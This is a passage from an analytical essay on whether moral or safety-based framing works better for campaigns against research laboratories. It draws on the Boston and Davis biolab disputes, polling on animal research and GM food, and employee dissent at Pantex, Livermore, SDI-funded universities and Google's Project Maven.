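She may have been right. University officials had said that local support was critical to winning the money, and Brickley reported in *West coast BSL competition heats up* that the National Institutes of Health wanted at least one of the laboratories on the West Coast. But NIAID (2003) said that it had chosen the sites primarily on scientific and technical merit. Any applicant was also likely to lose anyway, because only two could win.

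Press coverage suggests that other applicants lost without much of a fight. In *Community at Risk*, the sociologist Thomas Beamish counted the articles about the proposed laboratories in a local newspaper for each of seven applicants over the year before the award. The Davis paper published 237. Portland's paper published 20, Albany's 5, Chicago's 2 and Baltimore's 3, and the applicants in those cities lost too.

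Boston's opponents organised mainly after their university had won the laboratory. It was being built in a poor, densely populated area on the edge of Roxbury, and residents called the choice of site both dangerous and environmental racism. They wanted the university to keep the most dangerous germs out of the neighbourhood. They were unlikely to succeed because the mayor and the governor both supported the $178 million project and federal money was already committed.

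The residents could rely on a state law requiring developers to study their projects' effects on the environment. The developer's study covered a scenario in which someone dropped a container of anthrax, ten billion spores escaped into the air and every containment system failed. It found the risk to the public negligible, and in 2004 the state's environmental secretary accepted the study. Residents sued, pointing out that people don't catch anthrax from one another. The study had not considered the release of a contagious disease or compared the site with a less crowded one.

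The university and its partners replied that the law covered only likely harms, and that a release was very unlikely. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected this reading in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007). It held that the law applied if a release would be likely to cause damage, even if the release itself was unlikely. In a crowded city, a release would plainly be likely to do so, however careful the scientists were. This test was much easier for protesters to meet than the one German judges applied to the Large Hadron Collider, because the Boston residents did not have to show that an accident was probable, and nobody disputed that the germs could kill.

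The judges unanimously found the state's approval arbitrary and capricious and required another review. They did not stop construction, which was already 70 per cent complete, according to Boston University's *Ruling may stall opening of biolab* (2007). The law required officials to gather information before issuing permits, but did not require them to refuse any.

A National Academies committee then found that a draft risk study by the National Institutes of Health had not adequately identified the worst cases, though it said it was judging the draft and not the danger of the laboratory. The university could do less hazardous work in the building from 2012, but Boston's health commission did not give final approval for work with the most dangerous germs until December 2017. The first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018, according to *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is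 built* (When and Where in Boston). One researcher, who had moved from a similar laboratory in Germany expecting to start on Ebola soon, had waited nine years by the time WGBH (2018) interviewed her.

Fear of an accident was the main argument in both Davis and Boston. Opponents in Davis acted while the funder could still choose other applicants and had committed no money to their town. Opponents in Boston had a better legal means of challenging the project, but by the time they won in court the university had built most of the laboratory. This supports the sceptics, though Davis might have lost the bid even without any protest.

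Beamish spent five years studying Davis, Roxbury and Galveston, and found that the universities had promoted their laboratories in very similar ways, but residents responded differently because of each place's civic politics. People in Roxbury saw another imposition on a neglected black and minority neighbourhood, while people in Davis defended the town's right to run its own affairs. In Galveston, where people generally trusted their local leaders, no movement formed against the laboratory. This counts against the idea that a warning of danger works by itself. But it also suggests that a frame matters when it fits what local people already believe, and the findings are better at explaining who protested than what the funder or the judges did.

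### Which levers a message can reach

Defenders of framing can reasonably reply that a campaign's argument determines what pressure it can apply. The Boston residents could delay the laboratory for years because the law required an assessment of environmental damage. If they had argued only that research on biological weapons was immoral, the judges would have had no faulty study to overturn. Safety concerns had likewise allowed the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to regulate genetic research under its health powers.

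Moral objectors in Britain had no comparable tool. Animal experiments were lawful if they complied with a 1986 act. Mr Justice Grigson acknowledged that some people sincerely thought the experiments immoral, but held that researchers and builders were entitled to get on with lawful work. Greg Avery, one of SHAC's founders, defended direct action by saying, "If the political process worked then we would do it." Campaigners could still have tried to change the law, so their moral framing did not make it necessary to intimidate builders. But it left them fewer ways to win through official channels, which made suppliers and shareholders more attractive targets.

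Moral conviction may also help activists keep up pressure for longer. SHAC lasted 15 years, and activists held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites between 2000 and 2002 alone. Probably few people would protest that often over a clause in an environmental study. But Boston's dispute lasted about as long, and the laboratory's opponents relied mostly on claims about danger. A sense of injustice also sustained them, since the people living nearby had not chosen the laboratory. Accusing a laboratory of recklessness may therefore motivate people nearly as well as a moral objection while still giving them a claim to take to court.

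A campaign can win a concession easily and still change very little. In Boston, the safety claim led to a better study, but the laboratory opened once officials were satisfied with the answers. The pressure on Huntingdon's business partners threatened to close the whole company, but the government could defeat it by supporting the company. In both cases, the message helped determine where the campaign applied pressure, but the target's allies had more influence on whether the target gave way.

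Even commercial pressure can depend on what people think of the cause. After the big campaigns faded, activists turned to the transport companies that brought laboratory animals into Britain. In 2012 the ferry company Stena Line stopped carrying them, which closed the last commercial sea route. The science minister, David Willetts, asked the companies to explain themselves. According to Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre, which helps scientists deal with the press, the companies answered that most British people opposed animal research and very few defended it, so they saw no reason to defend it themselves. They thought their customers accepted the moral objection, whether or not they accepted it themselves.

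## Which framing won public support

The ferry companies seem to have exaggerated British hostility to animal research. In 2012, the year Stena Line stopped carrying laboratory animals, 66 per cent of Britons supported animal experiments for medical research, according to Faunalytics' *Views On The Use Of Animals In Scientific Research*. But support was 76 per cent two years earlier, so the companies may have sensed a real decline. Polls on animal research go back more than two decades and are useful here because campaigners have mainly condemned the practice as wrong.

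### Opinion on animal research since 1999

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans every year since 2001 whether medical testing on animals is morally acceptable or morally wrong. In 2001, 65 per cent called it acceptable (Baptist Standard, *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues*) and 26 per cent called it wrong (Physicians Committee, *Medical Testing on Animals 'Morally Wrong' Say 44% of Americans*, 2017). By 2008 the figures were 56 and 38 per cent (Faunalytics, *Gallup Values And Beliefs Survey*), and in May 2026 they were 45 and 48 per cent. The National Anti-Vivisection Society welcomed the 2026 result as the first time more people had called the testing wrong than acceptable (*Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*).

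The lead itself means little, since Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* described Americans as nearly evenly split, and Gallup asked only about 750 people about each item, with a margin of error of five points. But a fall of 20 points in 25 years is much too large to be sampling error.

Pew Research Center surveys on the use of animals in scientific research found a smaller shift over a shorter period. Pew's *Opinion About the Use of Animals in Research* reports that 52 per cent of respondents were in favour and 43 per cent opposed in 2009. Support had fallen to 47 per cent by 2014 and was still 47 per cent in 2018, when 52 per cent were opposed, according to Pew's *Americans are divided over the use of animals in scientific research*.

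British support for banning all animal research fell from 26 per cent in 1999 to 17 per cent in the late 2000s, according to Faunalytics' *Views On Animal Experimentation*. It rose again to 23 per cent in 2014 and 26 per cent in 2016, according to Clemence and Leaman's *Public attitudes to animal research in 2016* (2016), which reports a survey of 987 people by the polling company Ipsos MORI. The pollsters reworded their questions in 2014 and advise against comparing results from before and after, although they found no significant difference when they tested both versions side by side. Between 2014 and 2018, the share who objected on grounds of animal welfare rose from 31 to 38 per cent, according to MRCVSonline's *Survey reveals rising public concern about animal research*. The government then let the survey lapse and had not restarted it when a minister, Feryal Clark, answered a parliamentary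 question about it in February 2025.

### How the question changes the answer

Many people who call animal research wrong would still allow it. In June 2026, a few weeks after Gallup's poll, Ipsos asked 2,011 Americans which health problems would justify animal research if there were no other way to study them. Ipsos' *Most Americans Support Vet-Supervised Animal Research* (2026) reports that only 25 per cent said it was never okay. Fifty-six per cent accepted it for cancer, but only 26 per cent did for metabolism and weight.

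The sponsor of that poll had an interest in the result. Rise for Animals' *Inside the Poll Built to Save an Oregon Primate Lab* points out that the sponsor had formed to stop a primate research centre from becoming a sanctuary. The questionnaire also opened by explaining how animal research helps to develop treatments, whereas Gallup provides no explanation.

An introduction like that can make a large difference. In 2021 the Foundation for Biomedical Research, which defends animal research, asked about "the humane use of animals" to develop "lifesaving medicines for people and pets". Eighteen per cent called this morally wrong, compared with 39 per cent in Gallup's poll that year, according to Speaking of Research's *Context matters* (2022). The blog, which also defends animal research, calls the longer question more thought-provoking. But the question's wording also presents the experiments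 as humane and as leading to lifesaving medicines, both of which campaigners dispute.

Wording can also raise opposition. When the British pollsters mentioned animal welfare in 2016, 35 per cent said that scientists should not use animals, nine points more than supported a ban when they left it out. Acceptance in the same survey depended heavily on what the research was for:

| Use of animals | Britons who accept it, 2016 |
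|---|---|
| Scientific research, with no alternative and no unnecessary suffering | 71% |
| Medical research, with no alternative | 65% |
| All types of research, with no alternative | 39% |
| Testing chemicals that could harm people | 38% |
| Testing chemicals that could harm plants or the environment | 25% |

Public support for animal research also depended on the species. Shown a list, 48 per cent of respondents accepted using rats in medical research to benefit people, but only 19 per cent accepted cats, 18 per cent dogs and 16 per cent great apes. Henry Spira's choice of a cat laboratory therefore looks shrewd. No species had majority support, even though most people had accepted medical research in general, so naming the animal seems to weaken support by itself. A campaign that shows only dogs and monkeys benefits from this but gives a misleading picture of the work. In 2015 mice made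 up 61 per cent of the animals in British research, while the specially protected group that includes primates, cats and dogs made up 0.8 per cent.

About a quarter of people in Britain and the United States reject animal research on nearly any terms. In Britain, 26 per cent wanted a ban and 28 per cent would not accept the use of any listed species in medical research, close to the American figure of 25 per cent. Unease is much more common. 59 per cent of Britons rejected the statement that animal experiments did not bother them. At least a third of Britons therefore shared campaigners' discomfort with the experiments but did not support a ban.

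### Why protest can't take all the credit

None of these pollsters recorded who had seen a protest, a leaflet or a photograph of a laboratory. Gallup did not explain the trends in its 2026 poll, according to The Washington Times (2026). Several explanations fit those trends.

One possible explanation for the decline since 2001 is a general change of mood. Five of the 20 behaviours in Gallup's poll, including birth control and gambling, became significantly less acceptable to Americans between 2025 and 2026, and campaigns against laboratories can hardly be the reason. But a general change of mood can't explain the whole decline, because Americans have grown more accepting of most of the behaviours in the poll since 2001.

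Americans' acceptance of animal testing fell by 11 points between 2008 and 2026, while the share who called buying and wearing fur acceptable rose from 54 to 57 per cent. This makes it harder to attribute the fall to moral condemnation alone, because campaigners condemn fur for much the same reason and fur has no medical benefit to weigh against the suffering. People may have come to think that scientists no longer need the animals. NAVS itself gives part of the credit to substitutes such as computer models and organs-on-chips. Age is another possible cause, since Gallup said in 2017 that young adults were driving the change.

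Even if campaigners caused some of the decline, the polls can't show which argument worked, because American anti-vivisection groups were already using several at once in the 1990s.

### Measuring moral opposition

People who dislike a technology for any reason tend to call it dangerous too, so asking them for their reasons doesn't solve the problem. Psychologists have argued over this most thoroughly in the case of genetically modified food, which many people consider both unnatural and unsafe. In a Pew survey published in 2015, 37 per cent of American adults thought it safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of the members of a large scientific association. The public may have found warnings more convincing than scientists' reassurances, but many of the doubters might have opposed the food even if they had thought it safe.

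Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, tried to find out by asking directly about consequence insensitivity. In the summer of 2013 they surveyed 1,022 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. They kept the 859 who passed two attention checks, one of which caught anyone who would not rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, which were roughly as follows:

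1. I don't oppose it.
2. It should be prohibited however great the benefits and however small the risks.
3. Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
4. It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

The main classification used only the first two statements. People who opposed the technology and agreed with the second statement counted as absolute opponents. The researchers dropped 56 people who had contradicted themselves, which left 803. Of these, 515 (64 per cent) were opponents, and 366 of the opponents (71 per cent) were absolute. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that nearly half of Americans would want a ban even if somebody proved the food safe.

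In a pilot study, the same researchers randomly chose some of 355 online workers to rate ten arguments for the technology before answering the four statements. Two of the arguments were about preventing blindness and ending hunger among the world's poor. Absolute opponents made up 35 per cent of those who answered the statements first and 29 per cent of those who read the arguments first, a difference small enough to be chance.

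Edward Royzman and colleagues thought the second statement had misled people. In five studies reported in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, they found that most supposed absolutists either did not understand the statement or could not give a valid answer. When they clarified it and screened out people who couldn't answer it, absolute opposition fell almost to zero. They then helped opponents imagine a world in which genetically modified food was safe and useful, and most were willing to welcome it there.

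That is very nearly the safety test, and most of these opponents would have dropped their opposition. Someone who believes that modified food is poisonous may agree to a ban "no matter" how small the risks because they can't take the idea of a small risk seriously. The pilot study does not contradict this, since people can read that a food would prevent blindness and still think it will make them ill. Two other critics, Gray and Schein (2016), used the original data to calculate in *No Absolutism Here* that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgments as disgust did. Scott and colleagues rejected that figure, but even in one of their own analyses, perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions much more strongly than disgust did, at 0.53 against 0.14 on a common scale.

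The original researchers, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, have kept to their view. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), they surveyed 1,599 people and classed 81 per cent of American opponents, 87 per cent of German opponents and 93 per cent of French opponents as consequence-insensitive. These shares closely match figures they had presented in 2019, so the answers are probably at least six years older than the article. Consequence-insensitive opponents cared more about the issue than other opponents did, and were less willing to eat the food and more willing to take part in activism against it.

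Fear could explain much of that, because a person who thinks a food is poisoning children will also avoid it and campaign hard. Fear doesn't explain as easily why these people were more likely to say that the amount doesn't matter, since twice as much poison ought to be worse. Some of them probably do object on moral grounds, but Royzman's results make it unlikely that most do, unless his screening also removed sincere objectors who saw no point in imagining that the food was safe.

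The two camps also disagree about the emotion involved. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found that absolute opposition went with a tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange events, which they classed as fear. Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that the scales behind this finding were unsound. If psychologists can't agree which feeling they are measuring, campaigners who use an unsettling picture are unlikely to know whether it works as moral condemnation or as a warning about risk.

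It is also unclear why a quarter of Americans say that animal research is never okay. Some would object even if the research cured cancer, but others may have accepted the argument that results from animals mislead doctors, and would change their minds if they came to trust the results.

### Matching the argument to the listener

Experiments that compare messages avoid some of these problems because they assign arguments to people at random. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019), in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, gave people either moral or practical arguments against a view they already held. Moral arguments were more persuasive to people whose view rested on moral grounds, and practical arguments were more persuasive to everyone else.

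Research on genetically engineered food suggests the same. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) reported in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* that opponents responded specifically to rebuttals of the moral case against it. This would help explain why practical arguments had so little effect in the earlier pilot study. It is harder to reconcile with Royzman's finding that most opponents changed their minds once they could imagine the food being safe. Perhaps opponents find it easier to imagine a safe food than to believe a scientist who says that one they already eat is safe.

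Laboratories can also use moral arguments. If people object to animal research on moral grounds, a scientist may win more support by arguing that it would be wrong to abandon sick children than by listing the drugs that animal tests have produced.

In a hypothetical campaign, 1,000 people do not yet support the cause, and some of them see the issue in moral terms. A moral message wins over 20 per cent of those people but only 4 per cent of the rest. A practical message wins over 8 per cent of the morally minded and 12 per cent of the rest. The last column shows the result of matching, if the campaign can send each group the message that suits it.

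| Share who see the issue morally (illustrative) | Won by the moral message | Won by the practical message | Won by matched messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72 | 112 | 136 |
| 60% | 136 | 96 | 168 |

If *m* is the share of the audience that sees the issue morally, the moral message wins 0.20*m* + 0.04(1 − *m*) of the audience and the practical message wins 0.08*m* + 0.12(1 − *m*). The two are equal when *m* is 0.4. At these rates, a campaign would win more support with the moral message if more than 40 per cent of its audience sees the issue morally, and with the practical message if fewer do. Different rates would change the threshold.

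A campaign would struggle to find out what *m* is. Gallup's question doesn't measure it, because everyone has to answer in moral terms, including people who had never thought of animal testing as a moral issue. *m* also differs from the share who already agree with the campaign, because opponents can see the issue in moral terms too. The weapons designers at Livermore who believed they were preventing a war saw their work that way, and on this evidence a moral argument would have had a better chance with them than a practical one.

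The last column also depends on each group hearing only its own message. That is realistic for letters to different mailing lists, but much less realistic for a banner outside a laboratory. People who see both messages may suspect one of them is a pretext, as critics of the anti-vivisection groups did.

### What protesters do

People also judge a campaign by how its members behave, and the effect of that behaviour is easy to confuse with the effect of the campaign's argument. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) separated the two by having participants read about protests for the same cause that differed in how extreme they were. The examples included animal rights protests and campaigns for and against other causes. Participants supported a movement less when its members took actions such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, and in most of the experiments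 they also became less sympathetic to the cause itself. The researchers attribute this to participants identifying less with the protesters. They call it a dilemma because the same actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

British attitudes to animal rights protest fit these results. Clemence and Leaman reported that in 2016 about 70 per cent of people accepted leaflets, petitions and letters. Only 11 per cent accepted demonstrations outside the homes of people who worked in animal research, and 9 per cent accepted publishing researchers' identities without their knowledge. In the late 2000s, when the attacks linked to the Huntingdon and Oxford campaigns were recent, Faunalytics reported that 1 per cent accepted property damage, hate mail or physical violence.

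Those campaigns may also help explain why British support for a ban fell after 1999 and then recovered. The moral case against animal experiments hardly changed in those years, but activists' tactics did. Support for a ban was nine points lower in the late 2000s than before most of the intimidation, and it had returned to its old level by 2016, two years after the Huntingdon campaign ended. But scientists and ministers were also defending animal research much more openly by 2006, which could have lowered support for a ban even without the intimidation.

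A campaign that warns of danger would probably lose about as much public support by using extreme tactics as one that raises moral objections. Blocking a road annoys drivers whether the protest is about cruelty or contamination, although people who think they are in danger themselves may be more forgiving.

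## Which framing moved employees to refuse, resign or dissent

Most people lose nothing by accepting a campaign's argument, but a laboratory's employees may lose their jobs. Campaigners who condemn the research expect some employees to take that risk, because anyone who agrees that the work is wrong has a personal duty to stop. But agreeing also means admitting that they have done wrong, perhaps for years, and most people would rather find a fault in the argument. Condemnation should therefore lead a few employees to resign and many more to resent the campaign.

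Protesters can warn that research is dangerous without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so more employees will probably agree with a warning than with a moral objection. But a warning also gives employees a reason to stay and make the work safer, so it will probably lead more of them to complain and fewer to leave than a moral objection would.

Employees who leave quietly rarely explain themselves, so the evidence comes mostly from people who resigned in public or wrote about it later.

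### An appeal to bomb workers

The Pantex plant, 17 miles northeast of Amarillo, Texas, was the final assembly point for American nuclear weapons. In August 1981, after the Reagan administration decided to build the neutron bomb, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, Leroy Matthiesen, issued a statement against it. The Texas Observer's *Amarillo Bishop Says 'Resign'* (1981) printed the full text. Matthiesen mostly criticised the government for accelerating the arms race, but in one sentence he urged people who made the bombs "to consider what they are doing, to resign from such activities", and to look for peaceful work.

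Matthiesen objected to nuclear weapons but not to nuclear energy, which he wanted the country to use to produce food, clothing and shelter. According to *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, a scholarly article on the plant, he said that its workers were "in a sinful situation". This was a moral objection that better safety equipment could not have resolved.

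Pantex employed about 2,400 people, and the article reports that only one resigned. It gives no source for the number, and it would be easy to miss someone who left a year later without giving a reason. But there was clearly no mass departure, and a year after the appeal Holley (1982), in *How Much Is Enough?*, put the workforce at 2,500.

The bishop set up a Solidarity Peace Fund to give financial help to workers who wanted to leave Pantex, and a church charity, Catholic Family Services, offered them job counselling. The Battalion's *Charity continues job counseling* (1982) reports that many Pantex employees responded by cancelling their donations to United Way, which raised money for Catholic Family Services and other local charities. United Way's money did not pay for the counselling. In February 1982, Catholic Family Services tried to end the dispute by returning $10,000 that the bishop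 had given it, but it continued to counsel anyone who asked.

The cancelled donations are good evidence for the prediction about resentment, because the workers punished United Way merely for funding a charity that helped colleagues who might want to leave. Some people also accused Matthiesen of being a Russian spy. But Schaeffer (1999) found in *A Tale of Two Bishops* that many people in the town had been proud of his national prominence, and he remained bishop until he retired in 1997. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1991 that local people regarded his appeal as "pretty much history".

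Some employees had been uneasy before the bishop spoke. Matthiesen recalled in U.S. Catholic that parishioners had come to him with doubts about the morality of working at Pantex when he was still a parish priest, and that he had tried to reassure them. Catholic Family Services also reported several calls from employees interested in other jobs. So more people considered leaving than left, and some of them must have stayed for reasons other than disagreement with the bishop.

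Money may have kept employees at Pantex, which paid well and was the largest industrial employer in the Texas Panhandle. When Holley wrote, national unemployment was 9.8 per cent and two other local plants were about to close, putting some 262 people out of work. A bishop also had limited authority in a mainly Protestant region. Even in 1999, Catholics made up just 12 per cent of the diocese's population. Many employees also had their own moral view, that the bombs protected the country's freedom.

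Pantex was chiefly a factory, so its workers may have responded differently from scientists, who can more easily move to a university. But a similar appeal at a weapons laboratory had no clearer success. John Dear, a Catholic priest in New Mexico, said in AlterNet's *Freelance Troublemaker Leads Anti Nuke Charge* (2004) that he had encouraged about a dozen Los Alamos employees to quit over the past year, but he did not know whether any had. Dear said he condemned "not the people but the work", although someone who has spent a career on that work may still feel condemned.

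### What danger did at the same plant

Illness later led several Pantex employees to speak out. At a public meeting that the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, organised in Amarillo in June 2000, workers and their relatives described tumours and children born with severe disabilities. They blamed exposure to hazardous materials at the plant, and some accused supervisors of playing down the danger. One man said that people at Pantex feared retaliation more than being sick.

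These complaints were public dissent about what the plant did, and so a form of defection, but the speakers did not turn against nuclear weapons. One woman described her life at work after she fell ill as "absolute hell", and said employees had not known they were "the sacrificial lambs". She was still proud of having helped keep the peace through deterrence. In 2015 Pantex workers went on strike for the first time in 40 years, over health insurance. Their signs read "1,346+ sick, dead, or dying", a count of the employees who had applied to a federal compensation programme. The strikers also said they enjoyed their jobs.

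This roughly matches the second prediction. Danger gave loyal employees a grievance they could voice, and they asked for protection and medical care rather than an end to the work. But they spoke up because they had seen colleagues and relatives fall ill, not because a campaign had persuaded them. A warning from outsiders about a danger that nobody has yet experienced would surely have less force.

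The plant's neighbours behaved similarly. Texas Monthly's *Disarmed and Dangerous* reports that farming families beside Pantex did not speak out until 1991, when they learned that local businessmen had offered the government the families' land and water for an expansion. "We're not peaceniks," said Jeri Osborne, who chaired the county Republican party. Her husband Jim had thought the anti-nuclear protesters across the road were crazy hippies, but came to believe they had been ahead of their time. The threat to their farm made the Osbornes more sympathetic to people whose moral argument they had ignored for years.

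### Peter Hagelstein leaves Livermore

Peter Hagelstein was one of the most valuable scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which thousands of protesters blockaded in 1982. He arrived as a 20-year-old student from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoping to build an X-ray laser that would let doctors see structures inside cells. But according to Time, he found himself in what some people called a "bomb shop". In 1979 he began work on a computer program that helped to design X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. That breakthrough helped to inspire President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars.

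Hagelstein resigned in 1986. The Scientist's *So They Say* recounts that he sold his house, called the laboratory to say he had the flu, and went into hiding. People who knew him disagreed about his reasons, though the way he left suggests a troubled conscience. Maxon, a Livermore colleague, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he very much doubted that moral objections had much to do with the resignation. Richard Adler, a senior member of MIT's electrical engineering department, said that weapons work had troubled Hagelstein in the past, but believed he had overcome this.

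Neither man was neutral, since Livermore had just lost Hagelstein and Hagelstein was moving to MIT. Their accounts are also compatible, because Hagelstein could have had moral doubts for years and still have left mainly because a university would let him build the medical laser he had originally wanted to build. He can't confidently be counted as someone who left because of a moral objection, and still less as someone protesters persuaded.

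The Scientist offers one reason why others stayed. Besides generous funding and hard problems in physics, Star Wars offered scientists a way to ease their consciences, because physicists who were uncomfortable designing warheads could feel much better about working on weapons that were supposed to be defensive. Moral feeling can therefore keep people in a weapons laboratory as well as drive them out, if the laboratory offers a project they find morally attractive.

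Roy Woodruff, who directed Livermore's weapons programmes, objected instead on grounds of scientific honesty. He tried to correct what he considered extravagant claims about the X-ray laser by the physicist Edward Teller, and resigned his post in October 1985 in protest at being silenced, according to FoundSF's *UC Berkeley*, an account sympathetic to the laboratory's critics. Woodruff had worked there for 21 years. A person who believes wholeheartedly in nuclear weapons can make the same objection, so campaigners who divide staff into the guilty and the frightened would overlook someone like him.

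### The pledge against Star Wars money

University scientists found it much easier to refuse. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. By mid-1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

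The signers' technical objection was that no shield could be reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet attack. They also thought a partial shield would speed up the arms race, undermine arms control and make nuclear war more likely. They expected secrecy rules to restrict academic freedom on campus, and they argued that any researcher who took the money, even for harmless work, would lend a university's good name to the programme and help it win votes in Congress.

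That last argument was moral, because it made each scientist partly responsible for a policy that others had chosen, but it depended on the pledge's other arguments. If someone had shown that the shield would work and would calm the Soviet Union rather than alarm it, there would have been little wrong with lending it a good name. By the safety test, the pledge was therefore mainly a warning about use risk, with a duty added for those who believed it. Pacifists could sign it alongside physicists who were happy to take other Pentagon money.

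This combination avoided much of the weakness in each prediction. Most signers had never worked on Star Wars, so they didn't have to condemn their own past. They also couldn't justify taking the money to make the programme safer, because they thought its basic idea was the problem. Physicists were also judging a claim about physics, where they trusted their own opinion.

The signers gave up little, however. A professor who turned down a grant kept a salary, a laboratory and the chance to apply elsewhere, whereas a Pantex worker who took the bishop's advice lost all income from the plant. Many signers would never have applied for Star Wars money anyway, and officials said they had far more applications than they could fund. So 6,500 signatures can't be compared directly with one resignation at Pantex.

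David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the American military, resigned in 1985 from a well-paid panel on computing for the planned missile shield. He argued that nobody could trust the software, because it would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war, without having been tested under realistic conditions. He had no objection to defence work itself.

His resignation shows where the prediction about warnings needs correcting. Employees who think a danger can be fixed have a reason to stay and fix it, but those who think it can't be fixed have as good a reason to leave as any moral objector. A risk campaign's ability to prompt resignations therefore depends on persuading staff that no amount of care inside the laboratory would be enough, which is much harder than persuading them that the work is risky.

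### Project Maven

In 2018, Google was supplying software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned.

Google's managers replied that the software was for non-offensive purposes and could save lives by helping analysts avoid missing things. This did not answer the main objection, which was that Google should not be in the business of war. Software that identified vehicles perfectly would reduce the risk of a mistaken strike, but Google would be just as involved. The letter also warned that the contract would damage the company's reputation and its ability to recruit, a practical argument that a manager with no qualms about drones could take seriously.

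In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, but said it would continue other work with the military. The Google protesters achieved far more than Matthiesen, though his argument was no less moral. About 5 per cent of the parent company's more than 80,000 employees signed, but only about one person resigned for every 330 who signed. The signatures probably mattered more than the resignations, because managers could replace a dozen engineers but had to keep working with thousands of unhappy employees.

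It was also easier for Google to agree because the contract was a tiny part of its business, as the cat experiments had been for the American Museum of Natural History, whereas Pantex existed to assemble bombs. But the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

### Researchers who gave up animal experiments

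The psychologist Donald Barnes spent 16 years experimenting on monkeys for the United States Air Force. He trained them to keep a moving platform level and then exposed them to radiation, so that the Air Force could estimate how well a pilot would fly after a nuclear explosion. In his essay in *In Defense of Animals*, Barnes blamed his long acceptance of this work on "conditioned ethical blindness". People had rewarded him all his life for using animals, and nobody in the laboratory discussed whether it was right until he raised the subject near the end of his time there.

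By Barnes's account, he first doubted whether the results were useful. For years he accepted his superiors' assurances, partly because he didn't want to lose his status and income. Eventually he told his commander that officers in a nuclear war were unlikely to consult figures based on monkeys. The commander replied that the officers did not know the figures came from animals. Barnes left the laboratory and later worked for the anti-vivisection movement.

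John Gluck took longer to change his mind. He had trained under Harry Harlow, the psychologist known for raising infant monkeys in isolation, and later ran his own primate laboratory in New Mexico. In his memoir, *Voracious Science and Vulnerable Animals* (2016), Gluck says he gradually came to think that he and his colleagues had exaggerated the benefits of their experiments and taken too little notice of the monkeys' suffering. He eventually gave up the laboratory and turned to research ethics.

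Both men came to object on moral grounds and left the work for good, as the first prediction would suggest. But being called cruel was not enough to change their minds. Doubt about the benefits seems to have helped them look at the harm, perhaps because a researcher who believes an experiment will save lives can answer any accusation. The complaint that research is useless can therefore remove a researcher's best excuse for carrying on. Its critics miss this effect, and to outsiders the complaint may look like a pretext.

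Two memoirs are weak evidence. People also tend to simplify their pasts when they write about them, and a convert has a reason to describe their former self as blind. Many researchers hear the same arguments and never change their minds. Lester Aronson, for example, defended his cat experiments to the end.

### Moral language inside an organisation

In *The Money or the Morals?*, David Mayer, Madeline Ong and colleagues (2019) found that employees seeking their managers' support for social causes could be more effective using moral language than business language, provided that they connected it with the organisation's own values or mission. This was partly because managers who were reminded of their company's principles expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. The finding contrasts with the advice campaigners inside companies often hear, which is to talk about money because that is what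 managers understand.

Similar arguments fared very differently at Google and Pantex, partly because the Google protesters could appeal to their employer's own values. Employees who signed the Maven letter reminded Pichai of the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", which let them present their demand as loyalty to Google. At Pantex the mission was to defend the United States with nuclear weapons, and employees who took it seriously had a reason to reject the bishop's appeal, which drew on the values of a church to which most of them did not belong.

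The research is limited as evidence about laboratories because managers who back a social cause give up some money or attention but rarely have to close their own department. An engineer deciding whether to resign also faces a different choice from a manager deciding whether to back a cause. If anything, the findings suggest that moral language works best on people who can act on it without leaving their jobs, and at organisations that can agree to the demands without shutting down.

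### Jobs, colleagues and who joins

Across these cases, the number of people who acted tracked what they stood to lose at least as closely as it tracked the argument. Thousands of people signed a letter or a pledge, about a dozen left Google, and one left Pantex. In 2018, software engineers in California could expect to find another job within weeks. The bishop offered money as well as a sermon because he understood that workers who quit would lose their income, but ten thousand dollars would not have supported many families for long.

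Good prospects can't fully explain the resignations, because nearly all the people who signed the Maven letter had them and stayed. Many may have thought signing was enough, particularly once Google gave way. Others may have thought they could do more good from inside. Moral objectors can also reason this way if they oppose one contract rather than everything their employer does.

Colleagues also influence whether employees dissent. More than half of the professors in the leading departments signed the Star Wars pledge, so a physicist who refused might have had more explaining to do than one who signed. Barnes worked for years in a laboratory where nobody raised the subject. At Pantex, some workers asked Catholic Family Services about other jobs, while many of their colleagues stopped giving to United Way because it helped to fund that charity. People with private doubts learn from such reactions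 whether it is safe to mention them, so having a few people speak first may matter more than how they word their objections.

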